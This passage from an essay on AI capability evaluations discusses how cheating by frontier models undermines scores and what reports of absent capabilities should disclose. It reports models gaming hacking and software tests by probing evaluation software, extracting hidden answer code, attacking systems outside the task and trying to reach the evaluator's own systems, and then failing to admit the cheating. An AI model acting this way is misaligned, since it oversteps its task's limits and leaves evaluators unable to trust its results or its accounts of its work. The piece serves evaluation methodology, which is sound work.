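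The relevant score depends on who would use the model. A hacker can see whether an attack worked and try again, but someone following a chemical procedure may have no safe way to check it. A score that relies on an answer key would therefore exaggerate what that person could do.

Cheating is a more serious problem. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* defines it as reaching the goal by an action that is outside the task's scope or against its rules. Such a success is an artefact, although it may show skill at something else. In July 2026, AISI reported that every model it had checked for cheating on hacking tasks had attempted it. Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* reports that AISI checked five models, with 475 runs each. The models searched the internet for solutions, attacked systems that weren't part of the task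 and probed the evaluation software for the answer. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives GPT-5.4's rate as 14.1%, or about 67 of its 475 runs.

These figures count all attempts to cheat, including those that failed. AISI used another language model to review each run and find the attempts. That model may have missed some, so the true rates could be higher. AISI says it reads transcripts by hand for all the capability evaluations it publishes and that, to the best of its knowledge, no model has cheated successfully in those results.

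Asking the models about their cheating was unreliable. They described it as wrong less than half the time, and their written reasoning often didn't mention it. When AISI mistakenly made one task impossible to solve, the model tried to reach AISI's evaluation systems by running code on an outside service. Testers could include impossible tasks on purpose, because any pass must be an artefact.

Reading a sample of transcripts is not enough if cheating is rare. If a model cheats in 2% of runs, a tester who reads 30 transcripts has a 55% chance of seeing no cheating. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) recommends using AI tools to review transcripts for this reason, and it encourages evaluators to share how they did the review.

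Even when testers catch the cheating, they have to decide how to score it. METR (2026) faced this problem when it measured GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks. The model's detected cheating rate was higher than that of any public model METR had tested with the same harness. In one task it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR calculated the model's 50% time horizon in three ways:

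| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as successes | More than 270 hours | Not given |

Each way of scoring the cheated tasks makes a different assumption about how the model would have done without cheating. Suppose a model solves 4 of 20 long tasks without cheating, fails 6 and cheats on 10. Counting the cheated tasks as failures gives 20% and assumes the model could not have solved any of them. Counting them as successes gives 70% and assumes it could have solved them all. Leaving them out gives 40% and assumes they were no harder than the rest. The score without cheating could be anywhere from 20% to 70%, and the tester can narrow that range only by closing the loopholes and running the 10 tasks again.

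For GPT-5.6 Sol, leaving out the attempts removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks. METR doesn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It still concluded that the model would not enable fully automated AI research, but it based this claim of absence on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities, not on the 11.3-hour figure.

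### What a report of absence should disclose

A report that a model can't do something should give readers enough detail to judge how likely the tests were to find the capability. AISI asks evaluators to publish their limits on tokens, turns, cost and time. The results above suggest several further items:

- the tasks, the number of attempts at each, and the upper bound that follows if none succeeded
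- the prompts, tools and training that the testers tried, including those that didn't help
- whether they developed these methods on separate tasks
- the causes of the failures, and how many remained after repairs
- whether scores were still rising when testing stopped
- how they looked for cheating, and the score under each way of counting it
- whose resources the effort was meant to match

Companies can be vague about the last of these. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scores one policy 75% for matching its elicitation to likely attackers, and asks for more detail on the resources the company assumes those attackers have and the computing power it uses for fine-tuning.

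Evaluators should also say who could have changed their report. METR discloses that OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve its post on GPT-5.6 Sol. METR says the review did not change its conclusions, but warns readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

AISI's report on an early version of Claude Mythos Preview shows how to describe a failure precisely. The model could not complete Cooling Tower, a simulated attack on industrial equipment. AISI states that it allowed 100 million tokens, that performance on its simulated attacks was still improving at that limit, and that the model got stuck in the ordinary computer network before reaching the industrial part. AISI therefore doesn't conclude that the model is bad at attacking industrial systems. McFadyen and colleagues note that a newer version of Mythos Preview later completed both of AISI's simulated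 attacks. The newer version had received further training, so its success doesn't show whether the earlier one could have finished with more tokens.
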